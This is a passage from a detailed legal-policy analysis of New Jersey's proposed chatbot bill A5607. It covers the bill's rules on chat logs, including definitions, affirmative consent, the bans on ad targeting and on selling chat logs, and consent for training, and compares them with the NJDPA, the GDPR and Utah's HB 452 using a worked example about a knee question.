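# Chat Log Privacy Rules in New Jersey's Chatbot Bill A5607

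## The bill and the privacy law it would add to

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a proposed state law on chatbots, computer programs that converse with people, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Much of the bill concerns records of these conversations. People ask chatbots about their health, money and marriages, and chatbot companies can store those exchanges, study them, and use them to improve products or choose advertisements. If enacted, A5607 would forbid some of these uses and set conditions on others.

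New Jersey's general consumer privacy law, the New Jersey Data Privacy Act (NJDPA), has been in force since January 2025. It covers most large chatbot companies and regulates some of the same conduct as A5607, so the bill's effect depends partly on what the NJDPA already requires.

### Sponsors, vote and status

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor the bill, and Anthony Angelozzi co-sponsors it. They introduced it on 5 October 2026, according to the Newsweek article *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). On 19 October the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which Danielsen chairs, approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), an article on the state politics site Insider NJ, reports that Republican Antwan McClellan voted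 against it and fellow Republican Paul Kanitra abstained.

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. The committee can send it on as written or with amendments. The full Assembly would vote next, then the Senate, and if both passed it, Governor Mikie Sherrill would sign or veto it. The text could still change considerably during this process.

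The legislature attached an official statement to the bill, a summary of a few paragraphs that Pizarro reproduces. It lists seven things a chatbot provider could not do:

- draw on personal data from outside the chat to shape the chatbot's answers, unless the user's express request makes this necessary and the user has consented;
- process a user's chat log "under certain circumstances regarding advertisements";
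- process a chat log or personal data "under certain circumstances";
- use a label for someone's personality or behavior that came from profiling, beyond what the user's express request requires;
- sell a chat log;
- keep a chat log for more than two years, unless the law requires it;
- punish a user for refusing to let chats go into training, or for looking at their own chat log.

A provider would also have to publish certain information about its chatbot, let users download their chat logs, run a data security program suited to the amount and kind of data it holds, and check the chatbot every month for risks to users. Separately from the privacy rules, the bill would make chatbots products subject to strict liability, so a provider could owe damages for an injury even if it took all reasonable care.

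The summary of two of the seven prohibitions is very vague, since "certain circumstances" could mean almost anything. Outside accounts add a little detail. Giella describes restrictions on using chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and a consent requirement for certain uses of personal data. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists limits on the same three activities. The best guide to more exact terms is the document the New Jersey sponsors worked from.

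### The model bill behind it

A model bill is a draft law that an interest group writes for any legislature to adopt and adapt. EPIC wrote this one with the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and Fairplay, which campaigns against commercial practices that harm children. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), one from each organization, published the text in January as *People-First Chatbot Bill*. They borrowed wording from existing laws and bills where they could and left bracketed gaps for local choices, such as the age below which a parent must consent. They also tried to draft a text that would survive a constitutional challenge if industry sued.

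New Jersey's sponsors evidently built A5607 on the January version of the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which Winters, Williams and Bouffard revised in June. The January text restricts "profiling", which it ties to personality and behavior, and A5607's official statement repeats this language almost word for word. The June text restricts only "emotional profiling", which it ties to a user's emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities. A5607 also keeps January's monthly risk checks, whereas the June version calls for public information about risk assessments at least every quarter.

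The sponsors changed at least one number in the model bill. The January text let providers keep chat logs for ten years and the June text for five; A5607 allows two. The January text would also stop government bodies from compelling a provider to hand over chat logs without a wiretap warrant, and A5607's official statement lists nothing similar. The sponsors may have changed or dropped other wording too. A detail that appears only in the model bill therefore probably applies to A5607, but it may not.

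Most of the reasons for having privacy rules come from the same organizations. In the model bill's introduction, Winters and colleagues assert that nearly all commercial chatbots violate users' privacy. Their example of a harmful use of chat logs is targeted advertising, which they note Meta has already begun. They also argue that privacy rules should make chatbots safer. A chatbot that knows a great deal about someone can act more like a companion and manipulate that person more effectively, so limiting the data should weaken both abilities. They want the rules to protect adults as well as children because recent lawsuits describe severe harm to both.

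EPIC's counsel Kara Williams, one of the three authors, testified in person before the New Jersey committee. In testimony that EPIC published the day after the vote, Williams argued that providers now exploit users' personal data and that the bill would put "specific privacy protections over the information users give chatbots". Giella reports that EPIC's written testimony also listed suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation, financial scams and unhealthy emotional attachment among the harms of chatbots, and called the products "almost entirely unregulated".

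These arguments support different parts of the bill. The advertising example directly concerns what companies do with chat logs. Most of the harms in the written testimony concern what a chatbot tells people, which supports the liability rules but only loosely supports limiting how long a company may keep a transcript. The companion argument could link those harms to the privacy rules, but the model bill's introduction gives no evidence that less personal data makes a chatbot less manipulative. The phrase "almost entirely unregulated" is also hard to reconcile with the NJDPA, at least for personal data.

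EPIC also testified that one third of adults have used chatbots. That figure looks low for New Jersey, where a 2025 Rutgers University study, which Giella cites, found that 57 percent of residents had used ChatGPT at least once. The study also found that 59 percent favored strict regulation of AI.

### What counts as a chat log, and what counts as consent

The official statement uses its key terms without defining them. The definitions that follow are those of the January model bill.

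The bill defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation. The definition is broad enough to cover a bank's help window as well as ChatGPT. A user is a natural person of any age. The definition of a user does not mention where the person lives, and the bill's geographic reach was one of the points still unsettled when the New Jersey committee voted.

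Input data is any text, photos, audio, video or files that a user gives a chatbot. Winters and colleagues define a chat log more broadly, as any input data, any outputs the chatbot generated, or any record of either. A single typed question is therefore a chat log, as is the answer or a saved transcript of both.

Personal data is information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person or to that person's device, including inferences. If a company uses software to infer from a user's questions that the user is probably pregnant, that inference is personal data even though the user never typed it. The term excludes publicly available information, such as government records and news reports, but compiled profiles and biometric data do not count as publicly available. It also excludes de-identified data, which cannot reasonably be traced to a person or device. To rely on that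 exception, a provider must take technical measures against re-identification, commit publicly not to attempt it, and bind by contract anyone who receives the data.

The two definitions overlap, but only the definition of "personal data" has an exception for de-identified data. A "chat log" does not have to identify anybody. If a provider strips names and account numbers from its transcripts, they may therefore still be chat logs, subject to the bans on sale and on advertising uses. The provider could argue that the rules protect "a user's chat log", and that a transcript nobody can trace no longer belongs to any particular user. The definition gives that argument little support, but a court might accept it, and a one-sentence amendment could settle the question.

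"Process" is even broader and covers any operation on the data, including analysis, storage and deletion. A rule against processing a chat log for some purpose therefore prohibits doing anything with it for that purpose.

Several of the rules turn on affirmative consent. In the model bill this means a clear act by which the user freely gives specific, informed and unambiguous permission in answer to a specific request. The request itself has to meet conditions:

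- it stands alone, in a clear and conspicuous notice;
- it describes in plain language what the user would be agreeing to;
- people with disabilities can reasonably use it;
- it is available in every language in which the provider offers the chatbot;
- the option to refuse is at least as prominent as the option to agree, and takes no more steps.

A provider cannot infer consent from a user's silence or continued use of the chatbot. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, nor does closing or hovering over a piece of content. Agreement is void if a company obtains it through a misleading statement or a dark pattern, which is an interface whose substantial effect is to undermine the user's choice.

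A screen with one plainly worded question and two equally visible buttons would probably pass. A paragraph on page nine of the sign-up terms or a pre-ticked box would fail. Many companies would find the principle familiar, because the NJDPA also requires a clear affirmative act and does not count acceptance of general terms or agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent. The model bill adds rules on how a company must ask, mainly the separate notice and the rule that refusing can take no more steps than agreeing.

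### Why a shop could be a chatbot provider

A5607 imposes its duties on chatbot providers. Winters and colleagues define a provider as any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". The phrase "otherwise making available" extends the definition far beyond companies like OpenAI and Google.

Giella reads A5607 as a bill that would cover customer-service chatbots and apply to businesses that make chatbots available as well as to developers. A sporting-goods shop, for instance, might rent a customer-service bot for its website from a vendor that runs it on an AI company's large model. The vendor created the bot and distributes it, but customers can talk to it only because the shop put it on the site, which is a natural meaning of "making available".

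It is less clear whether the AI company at the bottom of this chain is also a provider. The model bill defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot, which suggests that a company that only rents out access to its model has not created a chatbot. But a modern language model can converse on its own, so it arguably meets the definition of a chatbot even if no one builds a product around it. The model bill's liability section also holds a provider responsible even when it "did not directly distribute the chatbot to the user", so a provider need not deal with users directly. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is a provider of that chatbot on either reading.

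If the shop and its vendor are both providers, each owes the full set of duties. Most privacy laws place the main obligations on the controller, the business that decides why and how to use personal data, and lighter ones on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The model bill doesn't make this distinction between providers. It recognizes outside processors only in its definition of selling, which excludes disclosures to a third party that processes data for the provider. So the shop could send transcripts to its vendor for storage without this counting as a sale. But if the vendor kept those transcripts too long, the shop might be held responsible, so it would want a contract that lets it require deletion.

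The definition of a provider also has no minimum size. A corner shop with a few hundred customers would fall under it.

### The New Jersey Data Privacy Act

That differs sharply from the NJDPA, which does not cover most small businesses. The act applies to a business that operates in New Jersey, or aims its products or services at the state's residents, and that meets one of two tests in a calendar year. The first is handling the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, not counting data used solely to complete a payment. The second is handling the personal data of at least 25,000 consumers and earning money or receiving discounts from selling personal data. The leading chatbot companies easily meet the first test, but the sporting-goods shop very likely does not.

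The NJDPA defines a consumer as a New Jersey resident acting as an individual or as a member of a household, and excludes people acting in a commercial or employment role. The act therefore does not cover an office worker who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on the employer's behalf, though the model bill's definition of a user would include that worker.

The NJDPA does not apply to insurers, state agencies, or banks and other financial institutions that federal financial-privacy law already covers. It also exempts health information that hospitals, doctors and health insurers hold under HIPAA, the federal medical-privacy law. Unlike many state privacy laws, it has no general exemption for nonprofits.

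A business covered by the act must tell consumers what data it processes and why. It must collect only data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, and it needs consent to use the data for a purpose that is neither necessary to nor compatible with those. The business has much control over these limits because it writes the disclosure. A chatbot company that describes its purposes broadly can collect and use data more freely than one that describes them narrowly. Consumers can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to get a copy they can take elsewhere.

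The act also requires businesses to get a consumer's consent before using sensitive data. This includes data that reveals a health condition, treatment or diagnosis, as well as religious beliefs, sexual orientation, immigration status, precise location and certain financial details. Businesses may sell adults' personal data, or use it for targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling, until the consumer opts out. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

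Unlike the NJDPA, A5607 names a particular record, the chat log, and removes the user's choice for some uses of it. A provider could not sell a chat log just because the user had not objected. The two laws would probably apply side by side, because a clause in the model bill preserves people's existing legal rights and remedies. A large provider would therefore have to satisfy both. A small provider would often be subject to A5607's chat log rules without having had to comply with the NJDPA.

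### The European comparison

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since May 2018, is the natural foreign comparison. It covers organizations established in the EU and many outside it that offer goods or services to people there, and it has no size threshold like New Jersey's. It starts from a stricter rule than the NJDPA: an organization may process personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. These include consent and the organization's own "legitimate interests", unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. Health data and a few other special categories need a further justification, such as explicit consent. Organizations must also collect no more data than their stated purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR has no separate chapter for chatbots, and it treats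 a transcript that relates to an identifiable person like any other personal data.

### A question about a knee

To see how the rules apply, suppose that the legislature passes A5607, that its definitions match the model bill's, and that it is in force by 1 March 2027. On that day a 50-year-old woman at home in New Jersey opens a general-purpose chatbot on her phone, signed in to an account under her own email address. She types that her left knee has hurt on the stairs for a month and asks what might be wrong. The chatbot suggests a few common causes, describes some exercises and advises her to see a doctor if the knee swells. The company that built the chatbot also runs it and saves the exchange to her account.

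Her question is input data, and the question, the answer and the saved copy are all chat logs. Her email address, her phone's identifier and anything else the company knows about her from outside the conversation, such as a record of the other apps she uses, are personal data. If the company's software attaches the note "possible arthritis" to her account, that inference is personal data too. The company is a chatbot provider. When she signed up, she accepted its terms of use, including a statement that it may use conversations to improve its services, and she has not answered any other request. Under the model bill's definition, she has not given affirmative consent to anything.

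The NJDPA also protects her because she is a resident acting for herself and the company handles the data of far more than 100,000 New Jersey consumers. Because she wrote about her own knee, the saved exchange reveals a health condition and is very probably sensitive data. HIPAA does not protect her, since the company is neither her doctor nor her insurer and does not work for either.

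## The ban on using or selling chat logs for advertising

The company in the knee example could earn money from the woman's question by showing her an ad for a knee brace. The model bill would ban it from using her question to choose the ad, even with her permission. A5607 probably contains the same rule, but its official statement is too vague about advertising to confirm the details.

### The three forbidden uses

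A chatbot provider could not process a user's chat log in order to:

- decide whether to show that user an ad for a product or service;
- choose a product, a service or a type of product to advertise to the user;
- customize an ad or the way the user sees it.

The obvious violation is choosing to advertise a knee brace rather than a garden hose because of the user's question. A system that held back all ads until a user sounded ready to buy would break the rule against using chat logs to decide whether to show an ad. Rewriting the brace ad to mention stairs would count as customizing it.

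Winters and colleagues kept this wording in their June revision but rewrote the profiling rules around it. New Jersey's sponsors probably kept it too, since their clearest change to the privacy rules, a shorter limit on keeping chat logs, made the bill stricter than the model. There is a small reason for doubt, because Giella writes that the bill would "restrict" advertising uses but "prohibit" sales. The sponsors may have added an exception, or Giella may mean that the clause names particular uses.

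The model bill's ban has no exception for consent, so users could not opt in to ads based on their chats. Other clauses in the same section do have one. For example, a provider may train a model on an adult's chats after getting affirmative consent. A court would probably conclude that the drafters deliberately left consent out of the advertising clause. The official statement on A5607 fits this reading, because it mentions consent for outside data and training but not for advertising.

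The clause also lacks an exception for safety. A provider that wants to keep ads out of conversations about suicide has to read conversations to identify them, and the clause forbids reading a conversation to decide whether to show an ad. When OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026, it promised to keep them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Taken literally, the model bill would outlaw the filter needed to keep that promise, and a provider would have to run ads in every conversation or in none. The January definitions of training and profiling both exempt safety work, so this looks like an oversight that the legislature could fix with a few words.

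### Three ways to choose a knee brace ad

The company breaks the rule if its software matches the woman's question to a brace maker's ad. Her question is a chat log, matching is processing, and the purpose is to choose a product to advertise. The rule applies even if the software looks only at the question she has just typed. Advertisers call this contextual advertising, where the ad is based on what someone is reading or asking at that moment and needs no profile of the person. Many privacy laws treat it leniently, but the model bill bans it in chatbots.

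The company might try to choose the ad from the chatbot's answer instead. A chat log includes the chatbot's outputs, but the definition of "process" mentions only personal data and input data. That omission probably would not help the company, because an answer linked to the woman's account is personal data. It might help if the user never signed in and the company could not link the answer to a person or device.

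If the brace maker instead pays to reach every user in New Jersey, the chatbot company doesn't need the chat to place the ad, so the rule allows it. The woman would see the same ad under the same answer and couldn't tell whether the company had used her question. Anyone enforcing the rule would need the company's records of how it chose the ad.

The company could also pick the ad because she looked at knee braces on a pharmacy's website last week. The advertising clause protects only chat logs, while the next clause, on training and profiling, covers "a user's chat log or personal data". So the model bill allows this ad too, as long as the company does not also use the chat to select her or to time the ad. The ad would have to appear separately from the chatbot's answer, because another rule restricts outside data in outputs. EPIC describes A5607 as limiting the use of "personal data" for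 targeting advertisements. That could mean the sponsors widened the model bill's clause, but EPIC was summarizing several rules in one sentence and may have used the term loosely.

The model bill would ban contextual ads in chatbots but still allow ads that depend on tracking people from site to site, which are usually more intrusive. This gives providers a reason to collect more data from elsewhere. Adding "or personal data" to the clause would remove that incentive, but it would also end nearly all targeted advertising in chatbots.

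### What counts as an advertisement

The model bill defines an advertisement as a promotion of a good, service or brand that the provider displays "in exchange for monetary or other valuable consideration, including access to data". The exchange must be between the provider and "the brand, good, or service". If a brace maker gave the provider its customer records instead of cash, the promotion would still count as an advertisement.

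A provider's promotion of its own products usually would not count as advertising, because nobody pays for it. The company could read the woman's question and suggest its own premium plan or fitness tracker. This favors companies such as Google and Amazon, which sell many products, over a company whose only product is a chatbot. It is unclear whether a promotion would count if a subsidiary paid its parent company for the placement.

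The sporting-goods shop with a rented customer-service bot would also benefit, because its bot could recommend the shop's own stock based on what customers type. But manufacturers often pay retailers to feature their products, and if a brace maker paid this shop to feature its braces, the bot's recommendation of them would become an advertisement.

Commissions are a harder case. Suppose the woman asks which brace to buy, and the chatbot names three and links to a store that pays the company 5 percent of any sale. The company could argue that it displays the braces because she asked, that the store pays for the sale rather than the display, and that the money comes from a retailer, not the brand. But the company shows links that promote a sale and expects to earn money from them, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "in exchange for". Its argument would be much stronger if the commission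 had no effect on which braces the chatbot named.

If these recommendations are advertisements, the company could not use her question to choose them, which would make them useless. Unlike the rules on profiling and outside data, the advertising clause has no exception for a user's express request, so a cautious provider would probably give up the commissions.

Paid political messages may fall outside the definition because a candidate is not obviously a brand, good or service. If so, a campaign could perhaps pay to reach people whose chats suggest they are undecided.

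### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

Several of the largest providers would have to change their practices. Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize ads since 16 December 2025. The ads appear on Facebook and Instagram rather than in the chat, and the practice continued in December 2026, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). Meta said before the launch that it would not use conversations about health, religion or politics for this purpose, so a question about a knee should not lead to an ad for a brace. The model bill would stop Meta from using any chat log to choose ads, whatever the topic and wherever the ads appeared.

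In February 2026, OpenAI introduced ads in the United States on ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers and, since October, next to generated images. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and history with ads. Users can turn personalization off, but OpenAI says they will still see ads "based on the context of your current chat thread". Ads chosen under either setting would break the model bill's rule.

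Advertisers can influence the matching by giving OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations in which their product might be relevant. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, tested this for the news site 404 Media by buying two ads that warned users that ChatGPT was not private. The hint described people discussing privacy, ChatGPT or current technology. OpenAI describes such hints as guidance rather than exact rules. Under the model bill, the company could not match them against chats at all.

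Other parts of OpenAI's system rely on data from outside the chat. An advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI looks for ChatGPT users who match. The advertiser can aim ads at those users only if there are at least 25,000 matches. With fewer, it can only exclude them from seeing its ads. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

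OpenAI also receives information from advertisers' websites. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes how this works. Companies that buy ads install a piece of OpenAI's code on their own sites. When someone visits, the code sends OpenAI details of the page and an identifier that OpenAI has already linked to the visitor's ChatGPT account. Buchodi, a security researcher, reproduced this on a phone and found 936 distinct advertiser trackers across 1,029 web addresses. If OpenAI chose ads from this information alone, the model bill's advertising clause would not stop it. At present, OpenAI combines this information with the conversation, and tells advertisers that its system considers "the context and intent of the current conversation".

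Microsoft's Copilot also shows ads in the chat. Google places ads in its search engine's AI answers. Its Gemini app had none as of 6 December 2026, though Zoltan reports that Google is hiring someone to bring ads to it. Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude had no ads. The rule covers Google's search ads only if the search page meets the definition of a chatbot, which requires it to simulate conversation. A search page that takes follow-up questions probably qualifies, but a one-paragraph summary above a list of links probably does not, even if the same model wrote it.

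### The argument over free access

OpenAI argues that ads help pay for the computing behind its free and low-cost plans, and that people comparing options may discover products they want. Users who dislike ads can buy a more expensive plan, or stay on the Free plan without ads and get fewer messages a day. OpenAI also says that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks and can't access chats. About a billion people use ChatGPT each month, so even a modest cut to the free service would affect many of them.

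The model bill would still allow advertising. A provider could sell ads that every user sees, as a television station does, and charge for a version without them. These ads would presumably earn less than ads based on chat logs, because most people who see an ad for a product such as a knee brace don't want one. It is unclear how much less, so it is hard to know whether providers would shrink their free plans or make less money.

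Critics also worry about incentives. OpenAI began charging advertisers per click in April, and advertisers can now compare its results directly with those of Google and Meta. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, Battelle (2026) expects OpenAI to modify its products if its ads perform worse. This prediction does not show that ads have changed any answers, but it helps explain why the model bill's ban applies even when users consent. A user can agree to see relevant ads without being able to tell whether the chatbot has begun to steer the conversation toward products.

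Providers could fairly reply that search engines have sold contextual ads for more than two decades. If A5607 follows the model, Google could sell an ad beside a search for "knee pain stairs", but a chatbot company could not sell one beside the same words. People tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box, which is a good reason for strict rules on chats about health or marriage trouble, but a weaker reason to ban a hotel ad when someone asks about hotels.

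### What counts as selling a chat log

The official statement is much clearer about sales, where it adds no qualification. The model bill also bans sales without qualification, so what the ban covers depends heavily on how "sell" is defined.

The bill defines selling as exchanging personal data or input data for money or anything else of value, or making "such data or use of such data" available to a third party. A chatbot company that licensed its users' conversations to another AI developer would plainly be selling them. It is less clear whether a free transfer would count. The words about making data available might apply even without payment, in which case a free transfer would be a sale, or they might be limited by the earlier words about payment.

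The phrase "use of such data" could also cover advertising. OpenAI does not give advertisers its users' chats, but it lets them pay to reach people based on what those people are discussing. This arguably makes the use of the chats available to a third party, in which case it would violate the sale ban as well as the advertising ban.

Three kinds of disclosure are not sales:

- sending data to a company that processes it on the provider's behalf;
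- sending data where the user directs this, or deliberately uses the chatbot to deal with a third party, and has given affirmative consent;
- passing on personal data that the user deliberately made public through a mass medium without restricting the audience.

The woman could therefore have the company send her chat to a physiotherapist. But a general permission to sell her chats would not qualify for the exception, because she would not be directing a particular disclosure.

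Trackers on chatbot websites would test these definitions. The Spanish research institute IMDEA found that six of nine AI chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers (reported in Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). Rejecting cookies left 80.8 percent of the outside services active. A title such as "Knee pain on stairs" shows what the user asked about, so it is very probably part of a chat log, and a working link could expose the whole conversation. If the tracker's owner only counts visits for the provider, the exception for outside processors applies. If the owner also uses the information for its own advertising business, and the provider gets analytics or cheaper ads in return, the transfer looks like a sale. California's attorney general took that view of similar wording in a 2022 case against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million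 to settle.

The model bill has no exception for the sale of a company, either. If a firm bought a failing chatbot startup's assets, including its stored conversations, the startup would be exchanging input data for money. To avoid this, the buyer could purchase the startup's shares instead, which would keep the logs with the same legal entity, or the startup could delete the logs before the sale.

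### What existing law already requires

The NJDPA lets people opt out of targeted advertising, but its definition leaves out most chatbot ads. It covers ads that a company selects using data on a person's activities over time and across unaffiliated websites or apps. It excludes ads based on activity within the company's own sites and apps, ads that respond to a current search or visit, and ads that answer a request for information. The opt-out therefore does not cover ads in ChatGPT that OpenAI chooses using ChatGPT conversations. Meta can make the same argument about Instagram ads based on Meta AI chats, since it owns both services. The opt-out more plausibly covers ads based on the browsing data that OpenAI gets from advertisers' sites.

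The act's consent rule for sensitive data offers more protection in the knee example, since the company very probably needs the woman's consent to use her question for advertising. Under A5607, her consent would not be enough. The bill would make a bigger difference to a question about hotels, because the NJDPA does not require consent in that case and gives no right to opt out of an ad chosen from the chat.

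The NJDPA also lets people opt out of the sale of their personal data, and since July 2025 businesses have had to honor browser settings that send this request automatically. The act does not count transfers to affiliates, or transfers in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy, as sales. The model bill has neither exception, so a chatbot provider could not assume that a transfer the NJDPA permits would be lawful under A5607.

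New Jersey also enacted a data broker law, P.L.2026, c.25, in June 2026. It began as Assembly Bill A5328, and LegiScan's *NJ A5328* (2026) describes the matching Senate bill as covering data brokers, data collectors and the handling of "certain sensitive information". A data broker is usually a business that trades in information about people who are not its customers. A chatbot company deals directly with its users, so it would not be a broker in that sense, although "data collectors" could be a wider category. A data broker law more obviously targets firms that might buy chat logs, while A5607 would stop chatbot providers from supplying the logs.

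In the EU, the GDPR gives people an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. Once someone objects, the company has to stop. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy relies on consent for personalized ads, which can draw on earlier chats. For generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, the policy relies on the company's legitimate interests. Legitimate interests would probably not be enough to justify an ad chosen from a question about a painful knee, since using health data normally requires explicit consent. For other topics, European law lets a company show contextual ads until the user objects.

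### A possible source in Utah

The model bill's three forbidden uses closely match a clause in Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. The Utah clause bars a supplier from using what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, choose what to advertise, or customize how the ad appears. Winters and colleagues borrowed from enacted laws, very likely including this one. They might also have found the wording in another state's bill, since *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) identifies data protection as one of six core requirements in chatbot legislation.

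Utah's rule covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy. Almost every conversation with them is sensitive, so a ban on contextual ads is easier to defend for them than for general-purpose chatbots. Utah lets a supplier use a conversation to decide whether to advertise the mental-health chatbot itself. The model bill is more permissive, letting providers promote anything they make.

HB 452 also covers untargeted ads. A mental-health chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must clearly label the ad and disclose any sponsorship. The model bill has no such requirement, so if the brace maker paid to reach every user in New Jersey, only general consumer-protection law would require the company to identify the message as an ad.

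## Consent before chat logs are used for training

The company in the knee example could also use the woman's question to improve the chatbot. The model bill is more lenient about this than about advertising because it lets adults consent, but the company would have to ask first. OpenAI and several of its rivals have instead trained on consumers' chats unless the user found a setting and turned it off.

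### How a chat becomes training data

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate which words to produce. Companies publish few details of how they train models on users' chats, but the general method is well known. The company selects some conversations, perhaps ones where the user complained or ones on topics the model handles badly. Software then removes names, phone numbers and similar details. It can easily find an email address, but it may miss an identifying remark such as "I coach swimming at the only high school in town".

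Employees or contractors may read some of these chats. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says authorized staff may look at a user's content for several reasons, including to improve its models unless the user has opted out. In the same FAQ, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

The company can then train the model in two main ways. In fine-tuning, a reviewer might write or pick a good answer to the knee question, and software adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. The other way uses a reward signal. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company uses this feedback to build a second model that predicts which answers people will like. The chatbot's model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

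### The rule for adults

Under the model bill, a provider could not process the chat log or personal data of a user over 18 for training "unless the chatbot provider first obtains affirmative consent". Winters and colleagues kept this rule in their June revision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), the federal version, also contains the rule. Representative Valerie Foushee introduced it in July.

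The official statement on A5607, which Pizarro reproduces, mentions training only once, in the ban on punishing users who refuse consent. That ban would make little sense if providers did not need consent, so A5607 very probably has the adult rule too. That rule would fall under the statement's vague item about processing chat logs or personal data "under certain circumstances".

For the woman with the sore knee, a valid request might fill the screen after she signs in:

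> **May we use your chats to train our AI?**
> If you agree, we will use what you type and upload, including anything about your health, to adjust the model behind this chatbot. Our staff may read some of it. If you say no, your service and your price will stay the same.
> [Yes, use my chats]  [No, don't use my chats]

The two buttons would be the same size, and closing the box would count as a refusal. The model bill does not specifically require a line about health, but consent has to be specific and informed, so a careful company would include one. The company should also say if it wants to use chats she saved before she agreed.

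Anthropic's 2025 request to train on Claude users' chats shows how a real request could fail to meet the bill's consent requirement. The company showed existing users a pop-up that combined the training question with new terms. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "on", so refusing took an extra step.

The model bill does not limit how often a provider may ask for consent. A user who refused on Monday could see the same request on Tuesday, though a court might eventually call the repetition a dark pattern. The bill also requires consent only from the user, although people often write about others. If a user pasted in an email about her sister's surgery, the user's consent alone would allow the company to train on it.

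### What counts as training

The model bill defines training as "the use of input data to adjust or modify a model". This definition is narrower than the consent rule, which covers chat logs and personal data. The difference matters most when a company trains on data the user did not type or upload.

If the company discards the woman's question and trains a smaller model on the chatbot's answer alone, it has processed a chat log, but it can argue that it has not used input data and so has not done "training". This gap is probably small in practice. An answer is much less useful for training without its question, and a company that feeds both into training uses the question even if it only wants the model to learn the answer. The answer may also repeat the woman's words.

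Ratings are harder to classify because input data is information that a user provides "to a chatbot", and a thumbs-up arguably goes to the company instead. But a rating is of little use for training unless the company knows which question and answer it refers to, so most training on ratings would also use input data. A company might avoid this by learning from millions of ratings that people prefer short answers, then training the model on invented questions. It is unclear whether that would count as using input data.

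OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to train on a whole conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out of training. Under the model bill, clicking a thumbs-up icon would not be affirmative consent unless a separate request had explained what the click meant.

The largest gap is personal data from outside the chat. Meta trains its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Users did not give those posts to a chatbot, so they are not input data, and Meta would apparently not need consent under this definition. The sponsors of the federal version may not have intended such gaps, since the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) summarizes the rule as covering "chat logs or personal data". Using that phrase in the definition of training would close most of these gaps.

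The rule also covers only the training of a "model", which means the system underlying a chatbot. A company wouldn't need consent under this clause to train a separate video recommendation program on chats. A memory feature, which saves notes about a user and feeds them into later conversations, probably doesn't count as training, because it changes the chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights.

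### The exemption for safety work

The definition excludes testing to identify risks of harm to users, changes that address those risks, and anything the law requires. If a chatbot missed signs of a blood clot in several conversations about leg pain, the company could retrain it on those conversations without asking the users, even if they had already refused consent.

This exemption is sensible because the people whose chats reveal a dangerous fault may be the least likely to answer a request to use their data. But the model bill does not define harm. Bad medical advice can hurt people, so much ordinary work on medical accuracy would qualify. A company might argue that wrong tax advice is harmful too, and the exemption could then cover much of what it already does.

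Rules from the attorney general might limit the training exemption. The January model bill directs the attorney general to describe the risks that providers must check for each month, and A5607 would also require providers to reduce risks under the attorney general's rules. A court could use that description of risks to interpret the exemption, although the definition of training does not refer to it. In the June revision, Winters and colleagues tied the checks to specific harms, such as suicide attempts and emotional dependence, but left the training exemption as broad as before.

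In another respect, the exemption is too narrow, because it covers risks "to users" and a chatbot can also help a user harm someone else. Suppose a fraudster gets the chatbot to write convincing messages to elderly people. Unless another law required the fix, the company would need the fraudster's consent to train the model on that conversation so that it refuses next time. The company could ban the fraudster and write its own training examples, but the real conversation might be more useful. Adding "or other people" after "to users" would solve this.

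### Chats without names

Companies often say they remove identifying details before training. Under the model bill, they would probably still need consent, because the rule for adults covers chat logs even if the logs don't identify anyone.

The argument that an untraceable transcript is no longer "a user's chat log" is weaker for training than for sales, because the company starts with a chat it can link to the woman's account. "Processing" includes modifying data, so removing her name in order to train on the rest is already processing her chat log for training. Without her consent, the company would break the rule before it had a de-identified chat to train on.

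The drawback of this strict consent requirement is that a provider could not train on a million anonymous questions about converting ounces to grams without consent for each one. But an exception for anonymous chats would depend on how well software can recognize identifying details in free text, which is difficult for outsiders to check.

### What happens if a user changes her mind

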